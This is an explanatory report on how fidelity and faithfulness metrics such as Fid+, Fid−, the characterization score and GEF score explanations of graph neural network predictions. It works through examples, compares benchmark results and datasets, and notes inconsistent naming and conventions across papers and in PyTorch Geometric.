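# Fidelity and faithfulness metrics for explanations of graph neural networks

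## What is a graph explanation, and why test it by changing the graph?

A graph is a set of nodes and the edges that join them. In a molecule, the atoms are nodes and the bonds are edges; in a social network, the people are nodes and their friendships are edges. A graph neural network (GNN) is a model that makes predictions about a graph or its nodes by repeatedly passing messages between connected nodes. In node classification, the GNN gives each node a label, such as the sport a member of a social network will take up. In graph classification, it gives the whole graph one label, such as whether a molecule causes mutations.

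An explanation of a graph neural network's prediction is the part of the input graph, in this report mostly a set of edges, that was responsible for the prediction. An explainer is a method that picks out this part. Different explainers often give different explanations for the same prediction, so researchers need a way to score them. Fidelity and faithfulness metrics do this mostly by changing the graph and measuring how much the model's output changes.

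### Message passing

Every node starts with a vector of numbers, its features, such as a code for the type of atom. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, break one layer of a GNN into three steps. The layer first computes a message for each edge from the current vectors of the two nodes at its ends. Each node then aggregates the messages that arrive from its neighbours. Last, an update function combines this aggregate with the node's own vector to give its new vector. With a sum as the aggregator, the formula that Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026) use in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* becomes

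$$h_v^{(l+1)} = \phi\Big(h_v^{(l)},\ \sum_{(u,v)\in E} c_{uv}\,\psi\big(h_u^{(l)},h_v^{(l)}\big)\Big)$$

Here $h_v^{(l)}$ is the vector of node $v$ after $l$ layers, $E$ is the set of edges, $\psi$ computes the message from $u$ to $v$, $c_{uv}$ is the weight on that message, and $\phi$ is the update function.

Three architectures recur in the experiments, and the difference that matters here is the weight $c_{uv}$. The graph isomorphism network (GIN) sets it to 1 and adds up the messages. The graph convolutional network (GCN) divides each message by the square root of the product of the two nodes' degrees, where a node's degree is its number of edges plus one for a loop to itself. The graph attention network (GAT) and its later variant GATv2 compute the weights from the node vectors and scale them to sum to 1 over each neighbourhood.

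In a GCN, a node with three neighbours has degree 4, because its self-loop counts as an edge. A message to this node gets a weight of 1/√8, or about 0.35, if it comes from a neighbour with no other edges (degree 2), and about 0.07 if it comes from a hub with 49 edges (degree 50). A GIN would give both messages a weight of 1. Deleting one edge in a GCN or a GAT can change the weight on another.

After one layer, a node's vector depends on its direct neighbours. After two, it also depends on their neighbours, because the second layer's messages are computed from the first layer's output. A GNN with $L$ layers therefore predicts a node's label from what lies within $L$ steps, or hops, of that node. Ying and colleagues call this region the node's computation graph. (GCN also depends slightly on edges outside this region, since the degree of a node $L$ hops away counts edges that lead further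 out.) In graph classification, the model pools the final vectors of all nodes by a sum, mean or maximum, and classifies the result. Any edge in the graph can then affect the prediction, although each node's vector still covers only $L$ hops.

### What an explainer returns

Many explainers give every edge a number. If only the order of the numbers counts, the output is a ranking of edges. If the numbers lie between 0 and 1 and scale the edges, they form a soft edge mask. A hard mask uses only 0 and 1, so it is equivalent to a subgraph. The edges with a 1 are the explanation, and the rest of the graph is its complement. *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (Longa, Azzolin and colleagues, 2022) describes how to turn a soft mask into a hard one by thresholding its weights. Different thresholds can give different explanations from the same mask.

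Soft masks and rankings both have weaknesses. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, warn that a soft mask can introduce evidence of its own, because an edge at strength 0.4 may carry meaning or noise that was not in the input graph. A ranking can miss the joint effect of edges that matter only together, such as those that close a cycle. Ying and colleagues point out that a sum of individual contributions cannot capture this effect.

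A few explainers appear throughout the literature. GNNExplainer learns a soft mask for one prediction at a time to find a small set of edges on which the model still makes the same prediction, then cuts off the low values. It uses continuous masks because even a graph with 25 edges has more than 33 million subsets of edges, too many to try one by one. *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (2020) introduced PGExplainer, which trains a small network to predict how likely an edge is to matter from the vectors of its two end nodes, and can then explain new graphs quickly. SubgraphX searches through connected subgraphs and scores them with an adaptation of Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among players. Integrated Gradients, first developed for other kinds of neural network, gradually raises the edges from zero to full strength and accumulates the gradient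 of the output for each edge, so that the edge scores add up to the total change in output.

All four methods explain an already trained GNN. A self-explainable GNN instead selects a subgraph and then predicts from it, so the subgraph serves as its explanation.

These outputs are not directly comparable, so a comparison of explainers partly reflects how their outputs were converted. SubgraphX selects nodes, and Di Mauro and colleagues note that it needs an extra conversion to rank edges. In their comparison of twelve explainers, Longa and colleagues converted edge masks into node masks by giving each node the average weight of its edges.

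### Two datasets: BA-2Motifs and MUTAG

BA-2Motifs is a synthetic dataset introduced in the same paper as PGExplainer. Each graph has a random base from the Barabási–Albert model, which grows a graph by adding nodes that connect preferentially to nodes with many edges. Attached to the base is one of two small patterns, or motifs: a five-node "house" (a square with a roof) or a five-node cycle. The motif alone determines the label. The original paper gives the size as 800 graphs, while later work commonly uses 1,000, half with each motif. The task is easy. *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2026) reports a three-layer GIN that classified all 200 test graphs correctly, although every node started with the same single feature, so only the graph's shape distinguished the classes.

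MUTAG is a dataset of molecules, each labeled by whether it causes mutations in the bacterium *Salmonella typhimurium*. Researchers commonly treat the NO2 group, a nitrogen atom with two oxygens, as the cause of mutagenicity and therefore as the correct explanation. Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*, instead accept carbon rings with either NH2 or NO2 groups, and they score an explanation against the valid answer it matches best.

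Papers also use the name MUTAG inconsistently, so two papers with results on MUTAG may have tested different molecules. *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile* (2024) describes MUTAG as 4,337 molecules. *DAG Matters! GFlowNets Enhanced Explainer For Graph Neural Networks* (2023) lists a MUTAG of that size in its table of datasets but calls it Mutagenicity in the text. Di Mauro and colleagues treat MUTAG and Mutagenicity as two separate datasets.

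### Plausibility and faithfulness

Plausibility is how well an explanation matches what people believe is the right answer. For example, an explanation that marks the NO2 group in a mutagenic molecule will look right to a chemist. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model used. If a GNN has learned to spot mutagenic molecules by their carbon rings alone, an explanation that marks the NO2 group is wrong about the model, even though it scores perfectly against an NO2 annotation. A faithful explanation would mark the rings and score badly against that annotation.

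Plausibility is simple to compute once annotations exist. Agarwal and colleagues use the Jaccard index, which divides the number of elements that the explanation and the annotation share by the number that appear in either. AUROC is also common. It is the probability that a random element of the annotated pattern gets a higher score than a random element outside it, so guessing gives 0.5. *Graph Additive Models disentangling feature, topology, and interactions* (2026) applied AUROC to two synthetic datasets with planted patterns. On a GIN, Integrated Gradients averaged 0.88 for the first dataset and 0.22 for the second, while GNNExplainer averaged 0.94 and 0.72.

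A score of 0.22 is far worse than guessing, so Integrated Gradients systematically ranked the planted nodes below the others. We can't tell from the score whether the explainer misrepresented what the GIN used or the GIN relied on something other than the planted pattern.

### When the annotation is wrong about the model

Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021) focus on this ambiguity in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*. They argue that an annotation describes how the data were generated, and that a model can reach the right labels in another way. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, summarises the pitfalls that Faber et al. found in the benchmarks of the time.

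One problem is the bias term, which can make a GNN output one class by default and switch only when it detects evidence for the other. On BA-2Motifs, such a model could learn to recognise the cycle and label everything else "house". It would classify every graph correctly without using the edges of the house. Scoring explanations against the house would then penalise an explainer that correctly left it out.

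Redundant evidence causes a milder version of this problem. If a model needs only three of the house's six edges to tell a house from a cycle, an explainer that returns exactly those three describes the model correctly, but its Jaccard index is 0.5.

The opposite error is also possible, because a trivial rule may recover the motif without using the model. Personalised PageRank, for example, follows a random walk that keeps restarting from one chosen node, and scores each node by how often the walk visits it. It never runs the GNN. *GraphFramEx* (Amara, Ying and colleagues, 2022) criticises the field's reliance on a few inadequate synthetic datasets, and according to Chaszczewicz it found that simple baselines of this kind almost always beat the purpose-built explainers on those datasets. This weakens the case for using plausibility to test explainers, because a method that ignores the model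 can be faithful to it only by luck.

Finally, if the GNN is poor at its task, a mismatch with the annotation may come from the model rather than the explainer.

A GNN with high accuracy can still have these problems. *GNNInterpreter* (2022) examined a GNN with an accuracy of 0.9964 on a synthetic dataset in which one class contains a motif named Complete-4. It found six other motifs that the GNN assigned to that class with a clearly higher probability than Complete-4. The GNN had learned a looser rule than the annotation describes, and the ordinary test graphs hardly exposed the difference.

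Faber and colleagues concluded that researchers should build better benchmarks, in which the designer controls what evidence a successful model must use. They built three, called infection, community and saturation. In the infection benchmark, as Longa and colleagues describe it, 50 of 1,000 nodes in a random directed graph are infected, and each node's label is its distance from the nearest infected node. The path from that infected node is the evidence, and a model can use little else to predict the distance correctly.

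According to Chaszczewicz, no method mastered all three benchmarks in the original tests. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (2025) reports a later algorithm that recovered 99.07% of the true paths in the infection task, compared with 91.12% for an earlier method. The comparison covered only nodes with a single correct path and excluded the most distant class, for which no path counts as correct.

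### Why change the graph

Controlled benchmarks are of limited help for checking an explanation of a real prediction. *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) notes that annotating graphs is laborious and takes domain expertise. Most people can tell whether a highlighted patch of a photograph shows a dog, but few can judge a highlighted part of a molecule. Yuan and colleagues add that in chemistry and biology even experts may not know the answer.

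Where annotations do exist, they can be unreliable. *Graph Neural Network Causal Explanation via Neural Causal Models* (2024) reports that none of the existing explainers it compared recovered even one annotated explanation exactly on the real-world datasets. It suggests this may be partly because the annotations are hard to define or inaccurate. The study instead used a looser criterion, which accepts any subset of the annotated subgraph with at least 60% of its size.

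Alternatively, a researcher can test an explanation by changing the graph. The trained GNN will produce an output for almost any graph, so the researcher can remove the explanation and see how much the output changes (Fid+), or keep only the explanation and see whether the output stays the same (Fid−). Longa and colleagues describe fidelity as relying on a model-based ground truth instead of a human one. An explanation can therefore score well for including edges that the model used, even if no chemist would have chosen them. The test also needs no annotation, so Amara and colleagues could compare explainers on ten real-world datasets that have no annotated explanations.

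Faber and colleagues did not endorse this solution, and Chaszczewicz reports two objections from their paper. First, deleting edges produces graphs that differ from the training data, so the output may change partly because the input is unfamiliar. Second, a model may assign a class whenever motif A or motif B is present. In a graph with both, removing A changes nothing because B still supports the prediction, so a removal test will rate A as irrelevant even though the model uses it. Keeping only A would preserve the prediction, so the two tests can give opposite results for the same edges.

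## How are the removal and retention scores computed?

An early fidelity score for GNNs was a removal test on nodes. In *Explainability Methods for Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, Pope, Kolouri and colleagues (2019) adapted several explainers from image classification to graphs. Each explainer gave every node a saliency value for how much it contributed to the prediction. To compare the explainers, the researchers hid all nodes with a saliency above 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, and measured how far the GNN's classification accuracy fell. They called the average drop over the classes fidelity.

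The cut-off is very low. Pope and colleagues scaled the saliency values to add up to 1 over all atoms of a molecule and both classes. A molecule with 25 atoms has 50 values, so an explainer that spread its saliency evenly would give each atom 0.02 for each class. That is above the cut-off, so the test would hide the whole molecule.

Something similar seems to have happened on BBBP, a dataset of molecules labeled by whether they cross the blood-brain barrier. A gradient-based explainer had the highest fidelity, 0.19, but it marked 99.8% of the atoms, so the test probably hid almost everything. Contrastive excitation backpropagation, which traces a prediction back through the network layer by layer, scored 0.18 while marking only about 59% of the atoms. A saliency cut-off does not fix how many atoms an explainer marks, so the two scores came from very different tests.

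### Fid+ and Fid−

Yuan and colleagues generalised the removal test in their survey and paired it with a retention test, which keeps only the explanation. They named the scores Fidelity+ (Fid+) and Fidelity− (Fid−). The plus and minus distinguish the tests and do not indicate the sign of the result.

The procedure for a set of $N$ graphs is as follows. The GNN's weights stay fixed throughout.

1. Run the GNN on the intact graph $G_i$. The class with the highest probability is the target class $y_i$.
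2. Convert the explainer's output into a hard mask $m_i$, if necessary by choosing a threshold or a number of top-ranked edges.
3. Remove the explanation, which leaves the complement $G_i^{1-m_i}$, and run the GNN on it.
4. Return to the intact graph, keep only the explanation $G_i^{m_i}$, and run the GNN on that.
5. Subtract each of these two results from the result for the intact graph, and average the differences over all graphs.

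In the probability version, the result is the probability $f(\cdot)_{y_i}$ that the GNN gives to the target class:

$$\text{Fid+}^{\text{prob}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(f(G_i)_{y_i} - f(G_i^{1-m_i})_{y_i}\Big)$$

$$\text{Fid−}^{\text{prob}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(f(G_i)_{y_i} - f(G_i^{m_i})_{y_i}\Big)$$

The label version only checks which class comes out on top. If $A(\cdot)$ is the share of the $N$ graphs for which the GNN predicts class $y_i$, the two scores are

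$$\text{Fid+}^{\text{label}} = A(G) - A(G^{1-m}), \qquad \text{Fid−}^{\text{label}} = A(G) - A(G^{m})$$

where $G$ stands for the intact graphs, $G^{1-m}$ for the complements and $G^{m}$ for the explanations.

A good explanation has a high Fid+, because the prediction changes greatly when the explanation is removed, and a Fid− near zero, because the prediction changes little when only the explanation is kept. *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2022) gives the usual interpretation that Fid+ measures how necessary the explanation is and Fid− measures how sufficient it is.

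The label formulas can be read in two ways. Yuan and colleagues define $y_i$ as the GNN's prediction on the intact graph, so $A(G)$ is always 1 and Fid+ is the share of graphs whose predicted class changes after the removal. But they also describe the score as a difference in accuracy, which would make $y_i$ the true label, as in the test by Pope and colleagues. The two readings can give different numbers when the GNN makes mistakes.

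Yuan and colleagues note that the probability version is more sensitive than the label version. In a two-class task, the label version records no change if the target-class probability falls from 0.95 to 0.55, but it counts a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 as a full change because the predicted label changes.

### A worked example

Suppose a GNN classifies four graphs into two classes, and an explainer has selected some edges in each. The table gives the probability of the target class in the three runs, followed by the two differences.

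| Graph | Intact | Explanation removed | Explanation only | Drop after removal | Drop with explanation only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.10 | −0.05 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.20 | −0.15 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Mean | | | | 0.25 | 0.1125 |

In the probability version, Fid+ is 0.25 and Fid− is 0.1125. Two of the drops are negative because the target class became more likely after the change. Negative drops offset positive ones in the mean, so Fid+ would be 0.38 without graph 3.

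With two classes, the prediction changes when the target-class probability falls below 0.5. Removing the explanation changes the prediction for graphs 1 and 4, so the label version of Fid+ is 2/4, or 0.50. Keeping only the explanation changes it for graph 3, so Fid− is 1/4, or 0.25. With three or more classes, the target-class probability alone would not be enough to tell whether the prediction changed, since the model can predict a class with a probability of 0.45.

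The same explanations therefore have a Fid+ of either 0.25 or 0.50, depending on the version. Both values are correct, but if a paper reports "fidelity" without naming the version, readers cannot compare its results with other work.

### Explaining the model or the phenomenon

GraphFramEx, by Amara and colleagues, addresses the ambiguity over the reference class by separating two purposes of explanation. A model explanation explains why the GNN made its prediction, so its reference is the predicted class, while a phenomenon explanation explains why the graph has its true label, so its reference is that label. Someone auditing a toxicity model needs a model explanation, but a chemist using the model to learn what makes molecules toxic needs a phenomenon explanation.

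For model explanations, their label scores are the shares of graphs whose predicted class changes:

$$\text{fid}_+ = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big(\hat{y}_i^{\,G_{C\setminus S}} = \hat{y}_i\big), \qquad \text{fid}_- = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big(\hat{y}_i^{\,G_S} = \hat{y}_i\big)$$

Here $G_S$ is the explanation and $G_{C\setminus S}$ is what remains of the computation graph without it. The class that the GNN predicts is $\hat{y}_i$, with a superscript if the graph has been altered, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. For phenomenon explanations, the scores compare each prediction with the true label $y_i$ and take the absolute difference:

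$$\text{fid}_+ = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big\lvert\mathbb{1}(\hat{y}_i = y_i) - \mathbb{1}\big(\hat{y}_i^{\,G_{C\setminus S}} = y_i\big)\Big\rvert$$

The phenomenon version of $\text{fid}_-$ is the same except that it uses $G_S$.

With two classes, the model and phenomenon versions of these label scores are always equal, because a prediction that changes must switch between right and wrong. They can differ with three or more classes. If the GNN's prediction changes from one wrong class to another, the model version counts the change and the phenomenon version does not.

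Amara and colleagues also define probability versions of the scores, which keep the sign of the difference for phenomenon explanations and take its absolute value for model explanations. Yuan and colleagues always keep the sign.

To see how much these choices matter, suppose the GNN misclassified graph 3 in the example and classified the other three correctly. Its accuracy on the intact graphs is 3/4. When the GNN is given only the explanation of graph 3, the target-class probability drops to 0.20, so the prediction switches to the correct class. Keeping only the explanations therefore makes all four predictions correct and raises the accuracy by 0.25. The signed score is −0.25 and the absolute score is 0.25, the same absolute score as if a correct prediction had become wrong.

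| Reference class | Output | Differences | Fid+ | Fid− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | Probability | Signed | 0.25 | 0.1125 |
| Predicted | Probability | Absolute | 0.325 | 0.1375 |
| Predicted | Label | Either | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| True | Probability | Signed | 0.325 | −0.0875 |
| True | Label | Signed | 0.50 | −0.25 |
| True | Label | Absolute | 0.50 | 0.25 |

All six rows use the same twelve model outputs, yet Fid− ranges from −0.25 to 0.25. The predicted class is the right reference for faithfulness because the aim is to find out what the model used, including when its prediction was wrong.

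### Combining the two scores

An explainer can do well on one test and badly on the other. Yuan and colleagues compared seven explainers and a baseline of random edge scores on BA-2Motifs, using the probability version. PGExplainer had the best Fid−, 0.0227, so the GNN's predictions hardly changed when it was given only PGExplainer's edges. But its Fid+ was 0.1126, far below the 0.4903 for random edges. SubgraphX did well on both, with a Fid+ of 0.8642 and a Fid− of 0.0686.

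The simplest way to combine the two scores is to subtract Fid− from Fid+. Some papers write the result as FidΔ. In the four-graph example, it is 0.1375 with probabilities and 0.25 with labels. For model explanations, the label version reaches its maximum of 1 when removing the explanation always changes the prediction and keeping only the explanation always preserves it.

Amara and colleagues instead proposed the characterization score, a weighted harmonic mean of Fid+ and 1 − Fid−:

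$$\text{charact} = \frac{w_+ + w_-}{\dfrac{w_+}{\text{Fid+}} + \dfrac{w_-}{1 - \text{Fid−}}}$$

The weights $w_+$ and $w_-$ set how much each test counts. With equal weights and the label scores from the example, the combined score is 2 × 0.50 × 0.75 / (0.50 + 0.75) = 0.60. With the probability scores of 0.25 and 0.1125, it is 0.39. If $w_+$ is 0.8 and $w_-$ is 0.2, the combined label score falls from 0.60 to 0.54, because the explanations did worse on removal than on retention.

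The characterization score is a harmonic mean, so it stays low if either part is low, and an explainer cannot make up for failing one test by doing well on the other. FidΔ is a difference, so it allows this trade-off. If Fid+ and Fid− are both 0.5, FidΔ is 0 and the characterization score is 0.50. If both are 0.9, FidΔ is still 0 but the characterization score drops to 0.18, because the explanations alone rarely preserve the prediction.

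Choosing between FidΔ and the characterization score can reverse a ranking. With the published averages for BA-2Motifs, PGExplainer beats random edges on FidΔ (0.09 versus −0.05) but trails them on the equally weighted characterization score (0.20 versus 0.47). PGExplainer's low Fid+ sharply reduces the harmonic mean used in the characterization score, while its excellent Fid− counts in full toward the difference. SubgraphX is far ahead on both, with a FidΔ of 0.80 and a characterization score of 0.90.

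The result also depends on whether the averaging or the harmonic mean comes first. The 0.60 above comes from averaging the label scores over the four graphs and then taking the harmonic mean. Taking the harmonic mean for each graph first gives 1 for graphs 1 and 4, which pass both tests, and 0 for graphs 2 and 3, which fail at least one, so the average is 0.50.

The formula also assumes that both parts lie between 0 and 1. Label scores for model explanations always satisfy this, but signed probability scores may not. For example, a Fid+ of −0.10 with a Fid− of 0.90 would make the denominator zero.

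### Related scores

In GNN evaluations, the probabilities of necessity and sufficiency are usually the label scores in another form. The probability of necessity is the share of graphs whose predicted class changes when the explanation is removed, which is Fid+. The probability of sufficiency is the share whose predicted class stays the same when only the explanation is kept, which is 1 − Fid−. In the example, these are 0.50 and 0.75, and their harmonic mean is the characterization score of 0.60. The terms come from causal inference, where they have a stricter meaning than these simple counts of predictions. There, they refer to what would have happened under a causal model of the process.

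*A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* calls the same share of preserved predictions "explanation accuracy". This score doesn't use annotations of the correct explanation, but the survey also uses "accuracy" for a different score that does use them.

Comprehensiveness is the probability version of Fid+. *BAGEL* (Rathee, Anand and colleagues, 2022) adopted it from a benchmark for text models, along with sufficiency, which has the same formula as the probability version of Fid−. *BAGEL* computes both scores for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the explainer's ranking and averages the five results, so its comprehensiveness score is not directly comparable with a Fid+ computed for a single explanation size.

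Agarwal and colleagues use a retention score that compares the whole list of class probabilities rather than the target class alone. If $p$ is the list for the intact graph and $q$ is the list for the explanation, the score is

$$\text{GEF} = 1 - \exp\big(-\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q)\big), \qquad \text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_c p_c \ln\frac{p_c}{q_c}$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and has no upper limit, so the formula uses an exponential to keep the score between 0 and 1, where 0 is best.

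In the example, the four graphs have GEFs of 0.04, 0.01, 0.32 and 0, with a mean of 0.09. Graph 2 gets a small penalty even though its target class became more likely, because the divergence is positive whether that probability rises or falls. The GEF also reflects changes among the other classes, which Fid− does not. Suppose a GNN gives three classes probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for the intact graph, and 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 for the explanation. Fid− is 0 because the target class, the first, still has a probability of 0.6, but the GEF is 0.20.

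### What PyTorch Geometric computes

Many researchers compute these scores with a function from PyTorch Geometric (PyG), a software library for GNNs. According to PyTorch Geometric's *Source code for torch_geometric.explain.metric.fidelity*, the fidelity function in version 2.5.1 follows GraphFramEx and returns Fid+ and Fid− for either model or phenomenon explanations. It implements only the label versions, so each score for a single graph is 0 or 1, and users have to average over many graphs to get a finer score.

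The function stops with an error message if the model is a regression model, which predicts a number such as a molecule's solubility. The label scores don't apply to such models because they don't predict a class that could change. A researcher could still measure how far the predicted number moves, but would have to write that code separately, and the result would depend on the unit of the prediction.

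The function also applies soft masks directly, whereas the procedure of Yuan and colleagues first converts them into hard masks. It uses the mask itself for the retention run and 1 minus the mask for the removal run. An edge with a value of 0.4 therefore has strength 0.4 in the retention run and 0.6 in the removal run. If an explainer gave every edge 0.5, both runs would have the same input, so Fid+ and Fid− would be equal. To test a definite set of edges, the user has to threshold the mask before calling the function.

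The library also offers the characterization score, with equal weights by default, and the unfaithfulness score of Agarwal and colleagues. In PyTorch Geometric's *Source code for torch_geometric.explain.metric.faithfulness*, version 2.7.0, the documentation gives the divergence as KL(p ‖ q), as in the formula above, but the code passes the two lists to PyTorch's divergence function in the order that yields KL(q ‖ p). Because the divergence is not symmetric, Graph 3 in the example would score 0.28 instead of 0.32.

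A later release of the library, PyG 2.8, includes 82 commits (recorded sets of code changes) since version 2.7.0, and its documentation still lists the explanation module. Because the details can change between releases, a paper that uses these functions should state the version.

### Conflicting names

Papers do not use the names consistently, and some names suggest the opposite of what the number means. The sufficiency score of Rathee and colleagues is a drop in probability, so a high value means that the explanation is not sufficient. Agarwal and colleagues abbreviate "graph explanation faithfulness" as GEF, although a higher score means a less faithful explanation. They report an average GEF of 0.7476 on graphs whose correct explanations are large, which is evidence that the explainers did badly on those graphs.

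Rathee and colleagues also use RDT-fidelity, which keeps the features in the explanation, replaces the others with random values drawn from the dataset, and measures how often the predicted class stays the same. Like Fid−, it tests whether the explanation is sufficient, but the two scores run in opposite directions, so a perfect explanation has an RDT-fidelity of 1 and a Fid− of 0.

Fid+ normally measures necessity, but two papers from 2026 associate it with a different property. One of them, *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (Proszewska and Siddharth, 2026), uses the phrase "fidelity+ (also called sufficiency)".

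The other case goes further and swaps the formulas. In *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026) first describe Fid+ as the change in prediction after removing the important parts, as Yuan and colleagues do. They then define Fid+ as a measure of how well the important subgraph preserves the prediction, and give it the formula for keeping only the explanation, while Fid− gets the formula for removal. With these definitions, a good explanation has a low Fid+ and a high Fid−.

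The swap also affects the characterization score. Zhang and colleagues print this score in its original form, which increases with Fid+ and decreases with Fid−. With their definitions, the label scores in the four-graph example become 0.25 for Fid+ and 0.50 for Fid−, and the characterization score falls from 0.60 to 0.33. A perfect explanation, which changes every prediction when removed and preserves every prediction when kept, would score 0 instead of 1. The mistake may be confined to the formulas printed in the appendix, and the code may be correct.

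The table lists the main scores by what they measure, with their values for the four graphs.

| What the score measures | Common names | Good value | Four graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean drop in target-class probability after removal | Fid+ (probability), comprehensiveness | High | 0.25 |
| Mean drop in target-class probability with the explanation only | Fid− (probability), sufficiency in BAGEL | Near 0 | 0.1125 |
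| Share of predictions that change after removal | Fid+ (label), probability of necessity | High | 0.50 |
| Share of predictions that change with the explanation only | Fid− (label) | Near 0 | 0.25 |
| Share of predictions that stay the same with the explanation only | Probability of sufficiency, explanation accuracy | High | 0.75 |
| Divergence between class probabilities with the explanation only | Unfaithfulness, GEF | Near 0 | 0.09 |

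When a paper's wording and formula disagree, the quickest way to identify the score is to check which graph goes into the second term. If it is the complement, the score measures removal and a large change in the prediction is good, but if it is the explanation, the score measures retention and the prediction should stay the same.

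## What do positive and negative scores mean?

The plus and minus in Fid+ and Fid− are only part of the tests' names, so either score can be positive or negative. A positive score means the target class became less likely after the change, and a negative score means it became more likely.

A simple GNN can produce every combination. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* describes a one-layer linear model that predicts whether a node has more red or more blue neighbours. Suppose such a model adds 1 for each red neighbour, subtracts 1 for each blue one, and converts the total into a probability of "red". A node with three red and two blue neighbours has a total of 1 and a probability of 0.73. The red edges alone give 0.95, and the blue edges alone give 0.12.

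| Explanation | Explanation removed | Explanation only | Fid+ | Fid− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three red edges | 0.12 | 0.95 | 0.61 | −0.22 |
| The two blue edges | 0.95 | 0.12 | −0.22 | 0.61 |

The rows mirror each other because removing the red edges and keeping only the blue ones produce the same graph.

### The four cases

A positive Fid+ normally means that the explained edges supported the target class, as the red edges do here. But deleting almost any edges can lower a GNN's confidence. In the comparison by Yuan and colleagues, random edges had a Fid+ of 0.12 on the BBBP molecules, higher than GNNExplainer (0.11) and another explainer, GNN-LRP (0.09). The explainers' positive scores are therefore not evidence that they found important edges. A higher Fid+ also does not always mean a better explanation. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*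 (2023) tested a GCN on BA-2Motifs and found that Fid+ peaked when half of the motif's edges were missing from the explanation.

A negative Fid+ means the model became more confident without the explained edges. The explainer may have picked evidence against the prediction, like the blue edges in the example. *ERASER* (2019), the benchmark for text models that introduced comprehensiveness, calls a negative removal score counter-intuitive if the selected words were the reason for the prediction. But the way the model makes predictions can also cause a negative score. A GNN that predicts "house" whenever it finds no cycle could become more confident in "house" after almost any deletion, because removing edges leaves less that resembles a cycle.

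A positive Fid− means that the GNN assigns the target class a lower probability when given only the explanation than when given the whole graph. The explainer may have missed supporting edges, or the GNN may misjudge the fragment because its training data contained nothing similar. *GInX-Eval* (Amara, El-Assady and Ying, 2023) gives an example from a GIN trained on MUTAG. The GIN classified explanations of toxic molecules as non-toxic, although they were valid toxic fragments, and its internal representations of them were closer to those of non-toxic molecules. Fid− would penalize the explainer for the GIN's error.

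A negative Fid− means the model is more confident with the explanation alone than with the whole graph. This happens when the complement contains opposing evidence. In a film review that praises the acting and criticises the plot, keeping only the praise should make a positive verdict more likely. An unfamiliar fragment can also cause a negative Fid− if the GNN is overconfident about it.

The sign of the score alone doesn't show whether the deleted edges were evidence against the target class or the model's output after the deletion is unreliable. A simple check is to delete random sets with the same number of edges. If the target class becomes just as likely after those deletions, the increase probably has little to do with which edges the explainer chose.

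### Signed and absolute averages

Signs also affect averages over many graphs. Yuan and colleagues average the signed differences, whereas *GNNShap* (2024), which explains predictions with Shapley values for edges, averages their absolute values. In the four-graph example, using absolute values raised Fid+ from 0.25 to 0.325 and Fid− from 0.1125 to 0.1375.

Opposite errors cancel in a signed average. If keeping only the explanation lowers the target-class probability by 0.40 on one graph and raises it by 0.40 on another, the signed Fid− is 0, the same as for a perfect explainer. Averaging the absolute differences instead gives 0.40.

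Absolute averaging has the opposite problem, mainly in Fid+, because it turns the −0.22 for the blue edges into 0.22. An explainer that always selected opposing evidence would therefore appear to have found support for the prediction. In the four-graph example, removing graph 3's explanation also made the target class more likely, yet the change raises the absolute Fid+.

*Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023), a study of text models, uses a third option, replacing negative drops with zero. For the four graphs, this would score opposing edges the same as irrelevant ones and give a Fid+ of 0.2875 and a Fid− of 0.125, each halfway between its signed and absolute means.

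The absolute mean is better for Fid− because any departure from the intact output is an error. For Fid+, the direction matters, so the signed mean is the better default. Reporting both takes no extra work and shows how much cancellation took place. The gap between them is twice the total size of the negative drops, divided by the number of graphs. In the example, the only negative drop for Fid+ is −0.15, so the gap is 2 × 0.15 / 4 = 0.075.

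### Why a lower Fid− is not always better

Yuan and colleagues treat lower values of Fid− as better. This works while the scores are positive, but many of their own scores are negative. SubgraphX had a negative Fid− on five of the six datasets. The lowest was −0.1085 on Graph-Twitter, where each graph represents a tweet, each node is a word, and the GNN predicts the tweet's sentiment. This score means that, on average, the GNN gave its predicted class about 11 percentage points more probability when it received only 30% of the tweet's graph than when it received the whole graph.

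SubgraphX ranks first among the seven explainers on this dataset when lower scores count as better. But if the aim is to reproduce the model's output, the best score is zero, and the ranking changes.

| Explainer | Fid− on Graph-Twitter | Rank if lower is better | Rank by closeness to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| SubgraphX | −0.1085 | 1 | 5 |
| GNN-GI | −0.0715 | 2 | 3 |
| DeepLIFT | −0.0382 | 3 | 2 |
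| Grad-CAM | −0.0245 | 4 | 1 |
| PGExplainer | 0.0887 | 5 | 4 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.1848 | 6 | 6 |
| GNN-LRP | 0.2060 | 7 | 7 |

Even the last column is only a rough guide, because the scores are signed means. Grad-CAM's −0.0245 could come from small changes everywhere or from large positive and negative changes that cancelled out.

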